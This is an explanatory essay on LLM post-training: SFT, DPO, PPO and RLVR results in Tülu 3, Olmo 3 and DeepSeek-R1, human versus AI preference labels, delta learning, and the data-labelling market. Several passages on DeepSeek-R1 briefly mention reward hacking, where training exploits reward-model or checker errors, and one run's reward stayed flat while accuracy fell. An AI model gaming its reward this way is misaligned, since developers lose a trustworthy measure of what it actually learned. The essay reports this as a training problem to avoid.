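PPO beat DPO by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general domains. One likely reason is that the PPO models wrote out their reasoning much more often, even when the prompt contained no worked example. Averaged over five datasets, PPO also scored 2.9 points higher in coding and 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. A larger reward model raised the GSM8K score further, from 53% to 58%, but raised the average over all tests only from 62.2 to 62.8. A developer who switches from DPO to PPO, or uses a larger reward model, could report a larger gain in mathematics from the same preference data.

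Six of the 14 datasets contained human judgements. The best of them raised the overall average by 1.3 points, compared with 4.2 for UltraFeedback. Votes from Chatbot Arena in 2024 lowered it by 5.3 points, mainly because the safety score fell from 91.8 to 58.1. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the site's volunteers tended to prefer more toxic answers. A set of fewer than 7,000 items with human labels on individual steps of mathematics solutions raised the reasoning score by 1.9 points. The datasets differ in their prompts and answers as well as their judges, so comparing them is a poor test of human against machine judgements. The results do show that the effect of human feedback on ability depends heavily on what people are judging.

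### Olmo 3: larger gains after SFT

A year after Tülu 3, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published a pipeline in which Ai2 had trained the base model as well. The Instruct models, which answer without a long stretch of reasoning first, went through the same order of stages with different amounts of data:

- SFT used about 2.15 million prompts, with GPT-4.1 supplying new answers where the old ones came from weaker models.
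- DPO used about 260,000 pairs, many of which simply set a strong model's answer against a weak model's.
- Reinforcement learning used about 172,000 prompts, nearly six times as many as in Tülu 3.

A program could check the answers to about 71% of the reinforcement learning prompts. The rest were chat prompts, and a language model scored the responses to them, so the final stage was not purely RLVR.

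| Skill | Test | 7B: SFT | DPO | Final | 32B: SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | MATH | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| Mathematics | AIME 2025 | 7.2 | 20.4 | 32.5 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| Code | HumanEval+, one attempt | 69.8 | 72.9 | 77.2 | 80.8 | 85.7 | 86.7 |
| Code | LiveCodeBench v3 | 20.0 | 18.8 | 29.5 | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| Knowledge | MMLU | 67.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
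| Knowledge | PopQA | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| Instruction following | IFEval | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| Instruction following | IFBench, unfamiliar constraints | 27.4 | 29.3 | 32.3 | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| Chat | AlpacaEval 2 | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Safety | Average | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

(The 32-billion-parameter model belongs to the updated 3.1 release.)

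In Olmo 3, DPO again brought large gains in chat and mathematics and a small one on MMLU. It lowered the 32B model's safety score by about 3 points and left the 7B model's almost unchanged, whereas it had lowered the safety scores of both the 8B and the 70B Tülu 3. IFEval scores barely changed at either size. They were already above 80 before DPO, as was the score of the 70B Tülu 3, which also barely changed.

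The final stage, reinforcement learning, changed most from Tülu 3 to Olmo 3. In Tülu 3, RLVR added less than 2 points on MATH at 8B and 70B. In Olmo 3, it added about 7 points at 7B and 32B. It also raised the 32B model's AIME 2025 score by 34.6 points, more than twice DPO's contribution, but lowered that model's AlpacaEval score by almost 10 points. Code scores now improved too, mostly from reinforcement learning at 7B and from DPO at 32B.

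These results suggest that preference training changes more than style. On AIME 2025, a competition test whose answers are whole numbers, DPO nearly tripled the score at both sizes. One mechanism is length, since the preferred answers in Olmo 3's pairs tended to be much longer than the rejected ones, and Ettinger and colleagues found that longer answers help with reasoning tasks. Writing longer answers is in one sense a change in style, but a model that writes out more of its working also solves more problems.

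Olmo 3 reports that DPO also raised its Think models' pass@k on AIME, for up to 32 attempts. This meets the stricter definition of a new ability, because after DPO the model solved problems that it had previously failed on every attempt.

### How the SFT model changes the later gains

Every gain in these tables depends on how good the model was when the stage began. Tülu 3's 8B model scored 72.8 on IFEval after SFT, and DPO raised that to 81.1, a gain of 8.3 points. When trained without the synthetic examples that Ai2 had built for instruction following, mathematics and code, the model scored only 53.6 after SFT. If DPO had started from that weaker model and still reached 81.1, the table would show a 27.5-point gain from DPO for the same final score.

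Ai2's SFT data improved substantially between Tülu 2 and Tülu 3. A Llama 3 model fine-tuned on the Tülu 2 examples scored 42.3 on IFEval and 14.0 on MATH, while a model of the same size fine-tuned on the Tülu 3 examples scored 72.8 and 31.5. The 17.5-point gain on MATH is larger than the gain from either DPO or RLVR in Tülu 3.

Olmo 3 Instruct also started from the Think model, whose own SFT had used about 2.27 million examples. In a trial at 7B, this starting point raised the average score after SFT by 3.3 points and the MATH score by 5.6. The "SFT" column in the Olmo 3 table therefore reflects two rounds of SFT, and skipping the first would have left more room for DPO to improve the scores.

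Olmo 3's mathematics scores show that later training stages can still produce large gains when the SFT model is already strong. Preference training also needs the right settings. Lambert and colleagues started from one early Tülu 3 checkpoint with an average score of 55.7 and used the same preference data throughout, but their results ranged from 46.8 to 57.3 depending on the algorithm and its settings. Because the lowest result was below the starting score, a team that tried fewer settings could have concluded that preference training does harm.

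### Fewer false facts from SFT alone

Factual accuracy is a good test of whether later stages do something that SFT can't. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, August 2026) starts from a known weakness of SFT. Training a model to reproduce answers that contain facts the base model never properly learned teaches it to state things it doesn't know. The model then guesses in the same confident tone when asked about other things.

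Their main remedy, Recall Rewrite, removes such facts from the training answers:

1. A language model, GPT-5-mini, splits each example answer into individual claims.
2. For every factual claim, it writes five questions that the claim would answer.
3. The base model answers each question twice.
4. The claim counts as known if at least two of the questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it.
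5. GPT-5-mini rewrites the example without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

Becker and colleagues applied this to 3,468 prompts and answers from OpenAssistant, a crowd-sourced collection, and fine-tuned the Olmo 3 7B base model on the result. They compared it with a model trained on the original answers and with Ai2's three Instruct checkpoints. They tested the models on WildHalu, which has questions about 500 varied subjects, half of them without a Wikipedia page, and on Biography, which has prompts requesting biographies of 500 people. They then used an automatic fact-checker to search for evidence for each claim in the answers.

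| Model | WildHalu: claims supported | Refusals | Biography: claims supported | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 after SFT | 77.9% | 7 | 30.7% | 9 |
| Olmo 3 after DPO | 76.6% | 25 | 45.7% | 200 |
| Olmo 3 after reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 29 | 51.8% | 229 |
| SFT on the original OpenAssistant answers | 77.9% | 6 | 37.3% | 3 |
| SFT on the rewritten answers | 82.7% | 40 | 47.3% | 120 |

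Olmo 3's two later stages together raised the share of supported claims on Biography by 21 points. Much of this gain came as the model began declining requests, and the finished model declined to write almost half of the biographies. On WildHalu, the two stages together added only 0.6 points, and DPO alone slightly lowered precision.

SFT on the rewritten answers, without any preference training or reinforcement learning, beat every Olmo 3 checkpoint on WildHalu. On Biography, it beat the SFT and DPO checkpoints but not the final model.

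The model trained on rewritten answers was more precise, but it also made fewer supported claims on WildHalu, about 6,700 compared with 7,800 for the model trained on the originals. Based on the published percentages, it made roughly 1,400 unsupported claims, compared with 2,200. It therefore gave up about 1,100 supported claims to avoid 800 unsupported ones, which is a good trade for medical questions but perhaps a bad one for trivia.

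A further experiment, on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, makes it more likely that matching the training data to the model's knowledge caused the improvement. Becker and colleagues varied only the proportion of known facts in the training set, keeping the prompts and the number of refusals fixed. When all the factual claims in the training set were known, 84.7% of the model's claims on WildHalu were supported, compared with about 79% when half or none were known.

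### Adding a gain and being needed for it

From a table of stage scores, it is tempting to reason that a stage added some points, so the model needed that stage to get them. The factual accuracy results show why this doesn't follow. Let $S(d,p)$ be the score after SFT on data $d$ and later training $p$, with $p=0$ for no later training, and let $d_0$ be the SFT data that the developer actually used. The gain that the later training added is

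$$A=S(d_0,p)-S(d_0,0)$$

The amount for which it was needed is

$$N=S(d_0,p)-\max_{d}S(d,0)$$

where the maximum covers every SFT dataset that the developer could have used instead. Nobody can try them all, but each one that somebody does try puts an upper limit on $N$.

For the share of supported claims on Biography, $A$ is 51.8 − 30.7, or 21.1 points. SFT on the rewritten data reached 47.3, so $N$ is at most 4.5. On WildHalu, $A$ is 0.6 and $N$ is at most −4.2, so SFT alone could do better than the whole pipeline. The later stages improved Olmo 3's precision on Biography, but better SFT data could have supplied most of that gain.

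This applies to only one quality of the model. The rewritten data was no substitute for the rest of Olmo 3's post-training, and Becker and colleagues don't claim it was. They tested general skills on Qwen3, where the model trained on rewritten answers averaged 68.9 on four tests, compared with 80.7 for Alibaba's fully post-trained version.

In mathematics and code, the most obvious substitute for DPO failed. Ettinger and colleagues took a development version of the 7B Think model after SFT, which averaged 70.3 on ten tests, and fine-tuned it further on the preferred answers from their preference pairs. The average fell to 64.5. DPO on the same answers paired with the rejected ones raised it to 72.9. The model had apparently learned all it could by imitating answers of that quality, but could still learn from the contrast with worse ones. Fine-tuning on better answers might also have raised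 the average.

They also ran reinforcement learning on the 7B Think model with and without DPO beforehand:

| Training path | Average of ten tests | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 |
| SFT, then RLVR | 71.9 | 62.4 |
| SFT, DPO, then RLVR | 74.1 | 64.2 |

On AIME 2025, DPO added 5.1 points directly after SFT, but leaving it out of the full pipeline lowered the final score by only 1.8 points because RLVR made up most of the difference. On the ten-test average, DPO added 2.6 points and leaving it out lowered the final score by 2.2, so most of its gain remained after RLVR. The average is more reliable because each score comes from a single evaluation run and AIME is a short test.

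The scores measured right after a stage can also understate what it contributes to the finished model. While preparing the Instruct models' preference data, Ettinger and colleagues limited how much longer the preferred answer could be than the rejected one in chat conversations. This lowered the AIME and MATH scores after DPO. But after reinforcement learning, the model trained on the shorter answers scored higher, possibly because the 7B model was limited to about 8,000 tokens per answer during that stage and could now fit more useful reasoning within the limit. Choosing the preference data by the scores after DPO would therefore have led to a weaker finished model.

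## How much of the preference signal still comes from people

Ai2 took most of the preference signal for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 from language models, so its results don't show whether people's judgements would have added more. To find out, researchers have to label the same pairs of answers twice, once with people and once with a model, and keep the rest of the training identical.

### One set of pairs, two sets of labels

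Lee, Phatale and colleagues ran this test at Google for *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is RLHF with a language model in place of the human raters. The researchers used three public datasets of pairs that people had already judged. One contained summaries of Reddit posts, and the other two contained chatbot replies, judged for helpfulness in one and harmlessness in the other.

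For each collection, the researchers trained one reward model on the original human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model. They then used each reward model to train a much smaller PaLM 2 model with reinforcement learning.

To label a pair of summaries, PaLM 2 Large wrote out its reasoning about them and then answered "1" or "2". Lee and colleagues used the probabilities of those two tokens as the label, so a split of 0.6 to 0.4 counted as a weak preference. Language models often pick an answer because of its position, so the researchers asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

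People then compared the finished models:

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels against SFT | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels against SFT | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences between human and AI labels in this table is statistically significant. AI labels did better on harmlessness. People rated 88% of the replies from the AI-label model as harmless, compared with 76% for the human-label model and 64% for the SFT model.

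The judge didn't have to be stronger than the model being trained. When the smallest PaLM 2 labelled the summaries, the trained model still beat SFT 68% of the time. In another version, the judge replaced the reward model by scoring each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. For helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting model were the same checkpoint, and the trained model beat that checkpoint 66% of the time. That training run used no stronger model and no new human labels, so the model must have been better at recognising a good reply than at writing one.

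But all three tasks depend on readers' opinions, and none has an answer key. The study therefore supports replacing human raters for summaries and conversation, but provides little evidence about doing so for mathematics or code.

The AI-label runs also used some human judgement, though they needed far fewer human labels than RLHF does. Lee and colleagues tried several ways of instructing the AI judge and kept the one whose labels best matched people's on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs for each task.

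### Learning from two weak answers

A second line of work removes the judge as well. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, proposed that a difference in quality between two answers can be enough to improve a model, even if neither answer is better than what the model already writes. They had two smaller Llama models answer Tülu 3's preference prompts. They then used DPO to train the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, after SFT, to prefer the larger Llama's answer in every pair, without checking which answer was better.

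Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, a talk about this work, add what happened when Tülu simply imitated the same answers. The scores are for GSM8K, the test of school mathematics:

| Model | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 44.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 75.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 76.0 |
| Tülu, then SFT on the 1B model's answers | 46.4 |
| Tülu, then SFT on the 3B model's answers | 70.3 |
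| Tülu, then DPO with 3B answers preferred to 1B answers | 81.5 |

Training Tülu to imitate the better of the two small models lowered its score by 5.7 points, while training it to prefer that model's answers to the worse model's raised it by 5.5.

The DPO loss explains how this is possible. Let $m$ be the value inside the sigmoid, which starts at zero and grows as the model comes to favour the preferred answer. A training step on one pair moves the parameters in the direction

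$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction of parameter change that raises a quantity fastest. SFT on the preferred answer uses only the first term in the brackets, so it makes everything in that answer more likely, including its mistakes. DPO subtracts the second term, which cancels much of what the preferred and rejected answers have in common.

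Suppose that Tülu checks its arithmetic in 80% of its solutions, the 3B model in 60% and the 1B model in 20% (invented figures). SFT on the 3B model's solutions would pull Tülu down towards 60%. In DPO, only pairs in which one solution has a check and the other doesn't affect this habit. If the two small models check independently of each other, only the preferred solution, from the 3B model, has a check in 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%, of pairs, and only the rejected one, from the 1B model, in 0.4 × 0.2, or 8%. Six times as many pairs therefore push Tülu towards checking as away from it, although Tülu already checks more often than either small model. If both small models also make a certain mistake in 30% of their solutions, the pushes for and against it are equally common and roughly cancel.

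The formula also has no term that stops the model at the quality of the preferred answer. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.12 when $m$ reaches 2, which weakens the update, but by then the model may have gone well past both answers. Geng and colleagues demonstrated this with bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote 5.9 headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4, while DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the number to 1.1, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings had almost no effect.

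DPO can amplify an unwanted difference in the same way. Ai2 adopted the method for Olmo 3, and Geng and Lambert list problems that followed, including a bias towards long answers and models that identified themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen.

The paper also proves a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier that sorts points into two groups. Each classifier is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that direction and the true one:

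$$\text{accuracy}=1-\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos(c)$$

where $c$ is the cosine of the angle. A student with a cosine of 0.8 is right about 80% of the time. Two teachers with cosines of 0.3 and 0.1 are right about 60% and 53% of the time, so imitating either would make the student worse. Training the student to prefer the first teacher's labels moves it along the difference between the teachers' directions, and that difference points partly towards the truth, by 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The rest of it is error. In a space with many dimensions, though, the teachers' errors are usually almost at right angles to the student's, so they do little harm if training stops early enough.

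### How weak the teachers were

The Llama result is only a mild case of improving a model with answers from weaker ones, because the 3B model scored just 0.3 points below Tülu on GSM8K. Two Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 0.5 billion parameters are a better example. They scored 66.2 and 39.2, yet DPO on their answers raised Tülu from 76.0 to 79.8.

The most successful preference pairs came from Qwen models with 3 and 1.5 billion parameters. Training on them raised Tülu's average on eleven tests from 57.2 to 63.4. Tülu 3's own preference data, which came from much stronger models and GPT-4o's ratings, raised it to 63.0. The Qwen 3B model's average was about the same as Tülu's, but it scored 63.1 on the competition problems in MATH, compared with Tülu's 31.2. Tülu's rise to 42.6 on that test may therefore be partly due to learning from a model that was better at math.

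Pairing answers from a larger and a smaller model didn't always help. Tülu got worse when it was trained on pairs in which the preferred answer came from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen and the rejected one came from the version with 32 or 14 billion parameters. Geng and colleagues suspect that training was making Tülu less likely to give answers that were much better than its own.

They also had GPT-4o relabel the best set of pairs. Its labels matched the rule of always preferring the larger model's answer 80.5% of the time, and training on them gave an average score of 62.9, slightly below the rule's 63.4. GPT-4o's labels gave a better score on TruthfulQA, though, 62.4 against 57.7, so reading the answers seems to have helped with truthfulness. In mathematics, the rule was enough to raise the GSM8K score by 5.5 points without anyone ranking answers, which is good evidence that preference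 training can improve a skill without new human feedback.

### What human labels can still add

The main reason to expect human labels to help is that an AI judge's mistakes may all be in the same direction. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) treats AI labels as a possibly biased substitute for human ones. Collecting more AI labels averages out random errors but does not remove a bias the labels share.

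Suppose users prefer the shorter of two correct answers 60% of the time, while an AI judge picks the longer one 60% of the time. A developer who trains a reward model on 100,000 of the judge's labels will get a very precise estimate of the wrong preference. With 400 human labels, the margin of error is about five percentage points, easily small enough to reveal the problem. The survey cites 2026 work on combining many AI labels with a few human ones, including proofs that such a mix can recover human preferences under certain conditions.

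This argument supports using a small set of human labels to check or correct the judge. Lee and colleagues in effect used human labels this way when they chose their judge's instructions. They also tried training on human and AI labels together and saw no improvement over human labels alone, although they think other ways of combining them might work.

The evidence is thinner for skills. Ivison and colleagues found that human labels on individual steps of mathematics solutions improved reasoning slightly, but no AI judge labelled the same steps, so we can't tell whether people were needed. The equal-budget comparison by Banerjee and colleagues doesn't settle this either, because the same money bought far more synthetic labels than human ones. A single human label could still be more useful than a single synthetic one.

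Defenders of human feedback can argue that AI judges learned their standards from people. This is a fair point about GPT-4o, since OpenAI trained the GPT-4 family with RLHF. A developer who uses GPT-4o's verdicts is indirectly reusing human judgements that OpenAI paid for.

The reply is weaker against Lee's experiment, because Google had fine-tuned that judge to follow instructions but had not trained it with reinforcement learning. The judge could still have picked up people's opinions from its fine-tuning examples, and it certainly did from pretraining, since the internet is full of reviews, corrections and arguments about what makes a good answer. But if that counts as human feedback, so does most of pretraining, and the common claim no longer has a definite meaning.

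In delta learning, no judge compared the answers, but earlier human judgements may still have shaped them because Meta and Alibaba had already post-trained the small models that wrote them. These experiments suggest that a developer loses little in ordinary conversation and school mathematics by not buying new ratings today, but they don't measure what would be missing if nobody had ever rated a model's answer.

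### From ranking answers to writing tests

Developers nevertheless pay people more than ever, increasingly for other kinds of work. According to Lambert, AI feedback began as a replacement for human preference labels and later spread to rubric-based rewards. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular request. A rubric for a company valuation might give two points for using the latest accounts and one for stating the assumed growth rate. An expert writes the criteria once, and an AI judge can then use them to grade thousands of attempts, whereas a ranking covers only the answers the rater saw.

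*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal Ifeng (凤凰网), describes this work through a contractor it calls Katya. She worked for Mercor, an American company that hires professionals to produce training data. On her first project, several hundred people invented requests that users might make, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail what made it ideal. Each task took hours. On her next project, which was closer to the older kind of work, she rated real conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot had followed instructions.

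According to the article, the change began with a worry that spread through the industry more than a year earlier. Chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for much practical work. Programming was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. Financial analyses and advertisements have no such test, so AI companies began paying professionals to write tests for such work.

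In China, Alibaba and ByteDance run platforms that recruit teachers, engineers, architects and other professionals. They pay 100 to 500 yuan per task for demonstrations of work such as drafting legal advice or assessing a company's profitability, according to Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026). Developers also buy records of people using software. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for one record of a user's behaviour and about 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a complex office task.

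The most elaborate products are environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task over and over. Hall (2026), in *There is no posttraining data commons*, breaks such a task into four parts:

- a world that resets to the same starting point after every attempt;
- an intent, meaning what the imagined user wants;
- tools for acting in that world;
- a grader that scores the result.

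Even for software, where programmers have already recorded most of these, usable tasks are hard to build. Hall's example is SWE-bench, a test that asks models to fix real faults in programs. Its creators began with about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 projects. Only 11,407 came with both a description of the problem and a suitable test, and only 2,294 of those ran properly. OpenAI then hired 93 programmers to review 1,699 of the tasks, and more than two thirds of the tasks failed. It kept 500 as a verified set, but a later audit found about a sixth of those faulty.

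Outside software engineering, people also have to build the environment in which the model trains. To train a model to use a computer, for example, they have to make working copies of existing websites. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* notes that AI companies have outsourced much of this work because it is slow.

This shift complicates the common claim. An ideal answer written by a lawyer is a demonstration, so it belongs to SFT. A rubric sets out a person's standards, but the person writes it before seeing the model's answer, and a program or an AI judge does the grading. Under a strict definition, neither is human feedback. Someone could therefore be right that human rankings add little to a model's skill and still badly underestimate the human work behind it.

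### What half a billion dollars buys

Six leading Chinese AI laboratories reportedly pay American data-labelling firms about $500 million a year, the most widely quoted figure for spending on this work in China. Forbes published the figure on 5 August 2026, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk. Two entrepreneurs in the data-labelling business gave it to Forbes and said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The estimate of the market's size is therefore second-hand, and the entrepreneurs sell to that market.

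Forbes's $500 million figure returned to the news on 11 November, when the newsletter ChinaTalk published its own investigation. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, ChinaTalk linked nine American companies to work for Chinese laboratories and reported evidence that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. It did not establish that all nine sold environments. The Forbes figure covers data labelling in general, with no breakdown of spending on environments or rankings.

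A second Huxiu article, *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), puts China's budget for advanced training data at one to two billion yuan, or at most about $300 million. That is less than the Forbes figure for American suppliers alone, so either the two estimates cover different things or at least one is far off.

American developers spend far more. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays The Information's figures from a financial document. Mercor took in $614 million in revenue in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of large AI models. Those developers thus paid Mercor roughly $560 million in six months, more than the six Chinese laboratories reportedly pay all their American suppliers in a year. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors.

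ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* calls expert data a core determinant of growth in capabilities. The large sums companies spend on people show that they expect the data to help, but spending is a poor measure of how much it helps.

Some of the money pays for evaluation, which Mercor also sells. Evaluation measures how good a model is without changing it. Prices depend mainly on how long the work takes and how rare the expertise is. GPT-4o's ratings for the Tülu 3 preference data cost roughly $10,000 by Geng's estimate, and a free rule based on model size worked just as well. A developer may pay a great deal for a small improvement that its rivals lack, and get a much larger one from labels that cost almost nothing.

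Some of the money buys poor data. Huxiu describes an order worth 5 million yuan that went through so many subcontractors that the people at the end of the chain received 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. Suppliers labelled the first 5% of the data carefully, since buyers were likely to inspect it, and padded out the rest. According to a summary by bayesiansapien (2026), Lambert reported in May 2026 that Chinese developers found the data on sale relatively poor and preferred to build their own.

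According to both Huxiu articles, buyers have responded by running ablations, in which they train the model with and without a supplier's data and compare the scores, and by blacklisting suppliers whose data doesn't help. Ablation is the right way to measure the data's contribution, but companies normally keep the results private.

Mercor's specialists prepared 1,928 tasks for further training of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large open model from Alibaba. Mercor reported that the model's success rate on a single attempt at 480 separate tasks rose from 16.11% to 27.29%, or about 54 more tasks solved, according to EconoTimes. The gain is large, but the training process contributed to it as well as the tasks the experts wrote. Separating the two would require training the same model on an equal number of tasks written by a language model.

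## DeepSeek-R1 and training on automatically checked answers

The common claim compares human feedback with fine-tuning on examples as sources of ability after pretraining. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model trained with neither. DeepSeek gave a base model problems with known answers and rewarded it for getting them right, and the model's score on a hard mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A comparison of human feedback with SFT leaves out that gain. Counting all reinforcement learning as RLHF would wrongly credit it to human raters, who judged none of the answers.

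### Rewarding answers that beat the group average

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained this model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with GRPO, the algorithm that scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt. The model wrote 16 answers to every question. A program compared each final answer with the known one or, for programming problems, ran the code against test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, went to answers that kept the reasoning and the final answer in their required places. GRPO then turned each reward into an advantage:

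$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, $\bar r$ is the mean reward of the $G$ answers in the group, and $s$ is the standard deviation of their rewards.

Suppose the model gets the ticket problem right in 4 of 16 attempts and formats all 16 correctly, so only correctness varies. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one attempt were right, its advantage would be 3.87, so right answers are reinforced more strongly when they are rarer. If all 16 were right, or all 16 wrong, every reward would equal the mean and the model would learn nothing from the question.

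Training then maximizes

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_iA_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

minus a small penalty for drifting from a reference model. The ratio $\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ now, divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function holds that ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a right answer from the example contributes 1.73 at first and 2.08 once it has become 20% more likely. Beyond that point the model gains nothing by making it likelier still, which keeps one lucky batch from changing the model too much.

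In these formulas, $r_i$ could come from a reward model trained on human rankings instead of a program. Guo and colleagues avoided reward models for reasoning because, in long training runs, the language model tends to exploit the reward model's errors, which is known as reward hacking. The problem is milder with programs, but they can still check the wrong thing. In one of Verma's runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

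### Mathematics without demonstrations or ratings

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters. It trained for 10,400 steps, making 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. It scored 77.9% on AIME 2024 with a single attempt per problem, and taking the most common answer among several attempts raised the score to 86.7%. During training, its answers grew much longer, and it began to check its steps and try alternative methods, although nobody had given it examples of either.

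People still contributed to this result by writing problems and answer keys. DeepSeek did not use worked solutions or people's opinions of the model's answers, which are both more expensive.

Human feedback may still have influenced R1-Zero through its pretraining data. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version of the same paper, reports that some of the web pages used in pretraining contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and OpenAI had trained its chat models on human ratings. The longer version also says that the pretraining text included a great deal of mathematics and code, which let the base model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. The 62-point gain therefore depended on the base model's existing mathematical ability.

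R1-Zero was unpleasant to use. It mixed Chinese and English within one answer, its reasoning was hard to read, and it scored only 46.6 on IFEval, a test of following instructions. DeepSeek had left out SFT as well as human feedback, and a few thousand demonstrations fixed much of the problem. The lack of human feedback therefore doesn't fully explain these faults, even though they roughly fit the common claim that a model trained without it does well on exams but gives untidy answers.

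### Preference rewards in the last 400 steps

DeepSeek built its main release, R1, in four stages:

1. SFT on several thousand long, readable solutions.
2. RLVR, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. SFT on about 800,000 examples, the figure given in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey. They combined the best of the model's own solutions with examples of writing and other general tasks.
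4. Reinforcement learning on a mixture of checkable problems and general requests.

The first column of scores below belongs to R1-Zero, a separate model, and the other four follow R1 through its stages:

| Test | R1-Zero | First SFT | RLVR | Second SFT | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate science | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
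| LiveCodeBench, programming | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot, code editing | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2, chat | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard, chat | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because Guo and colleagues found that longer training on them risked reward hacking. Even the helpfulness preferences came from DeepSeek-V3, the company's own chat model, rather than from human raters. The model judged each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs with a clear winner.

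The final stage raised AlpacaEval by 25.5 points and Arena-Hard by 16.7, but AIME by only 1.7 and GPQA by 0.3. The earlier RLVR stage had added 15 points on AIME, while Arena-Hard fell by 3.8. So the preference rewards probably produced most of the final stage's gains in chat. We can't be certain, because the final stage also continued RLVR, and DeepSeek-V3 judged the pairs using Arena-Hard's prompt format, which may have helped on that test.

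The demonstrations and preference rewards did little to improve results in competition mathematics. R1 scored 1.9 points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, about half a problem out of 30, and 9.3 points lower on problems from a Chinese high school olympiad. Code editing fits the common claim better. The largest gain on Aider-Polyglot, 19.2 points, came from the second round of supervised fine-tuning, which included software engineering examples.

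The first SFT stage raised the score from the base model's 15.6 to 59.0, but DeepSeek made the SFT examples from solutions that R1-Zero had generated. Because SFT was passing on an ability that RLVR had produced, the gain is weaker evidence for fine-tuning on examples than it appears.

### Small models taught by a large one

In its January 2025 report, DeepSeek compared RLVR with distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Both methods were tested on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model. One copy went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on its own attempts and reached 47.0% on AIME 2024. The distilled copy had only SFT, on the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage, and reached 72.6%. On LiveCodeBench, the RLVR copy scored 40.2% and the distilled copy scored 57.2%.

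This result clearly favors SFT for training a small model. A worked solution gives the model a training signal at every token, while a reward is a single number for an answer that may be thousands of tokens long. The small model also has to happen to produce a good solution before RLVR can reinforce it. But these examples, too, passed on what a much larger model had learned through RLVR, so SFT had not replaced RLVR.

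### New ability or more reliable ability

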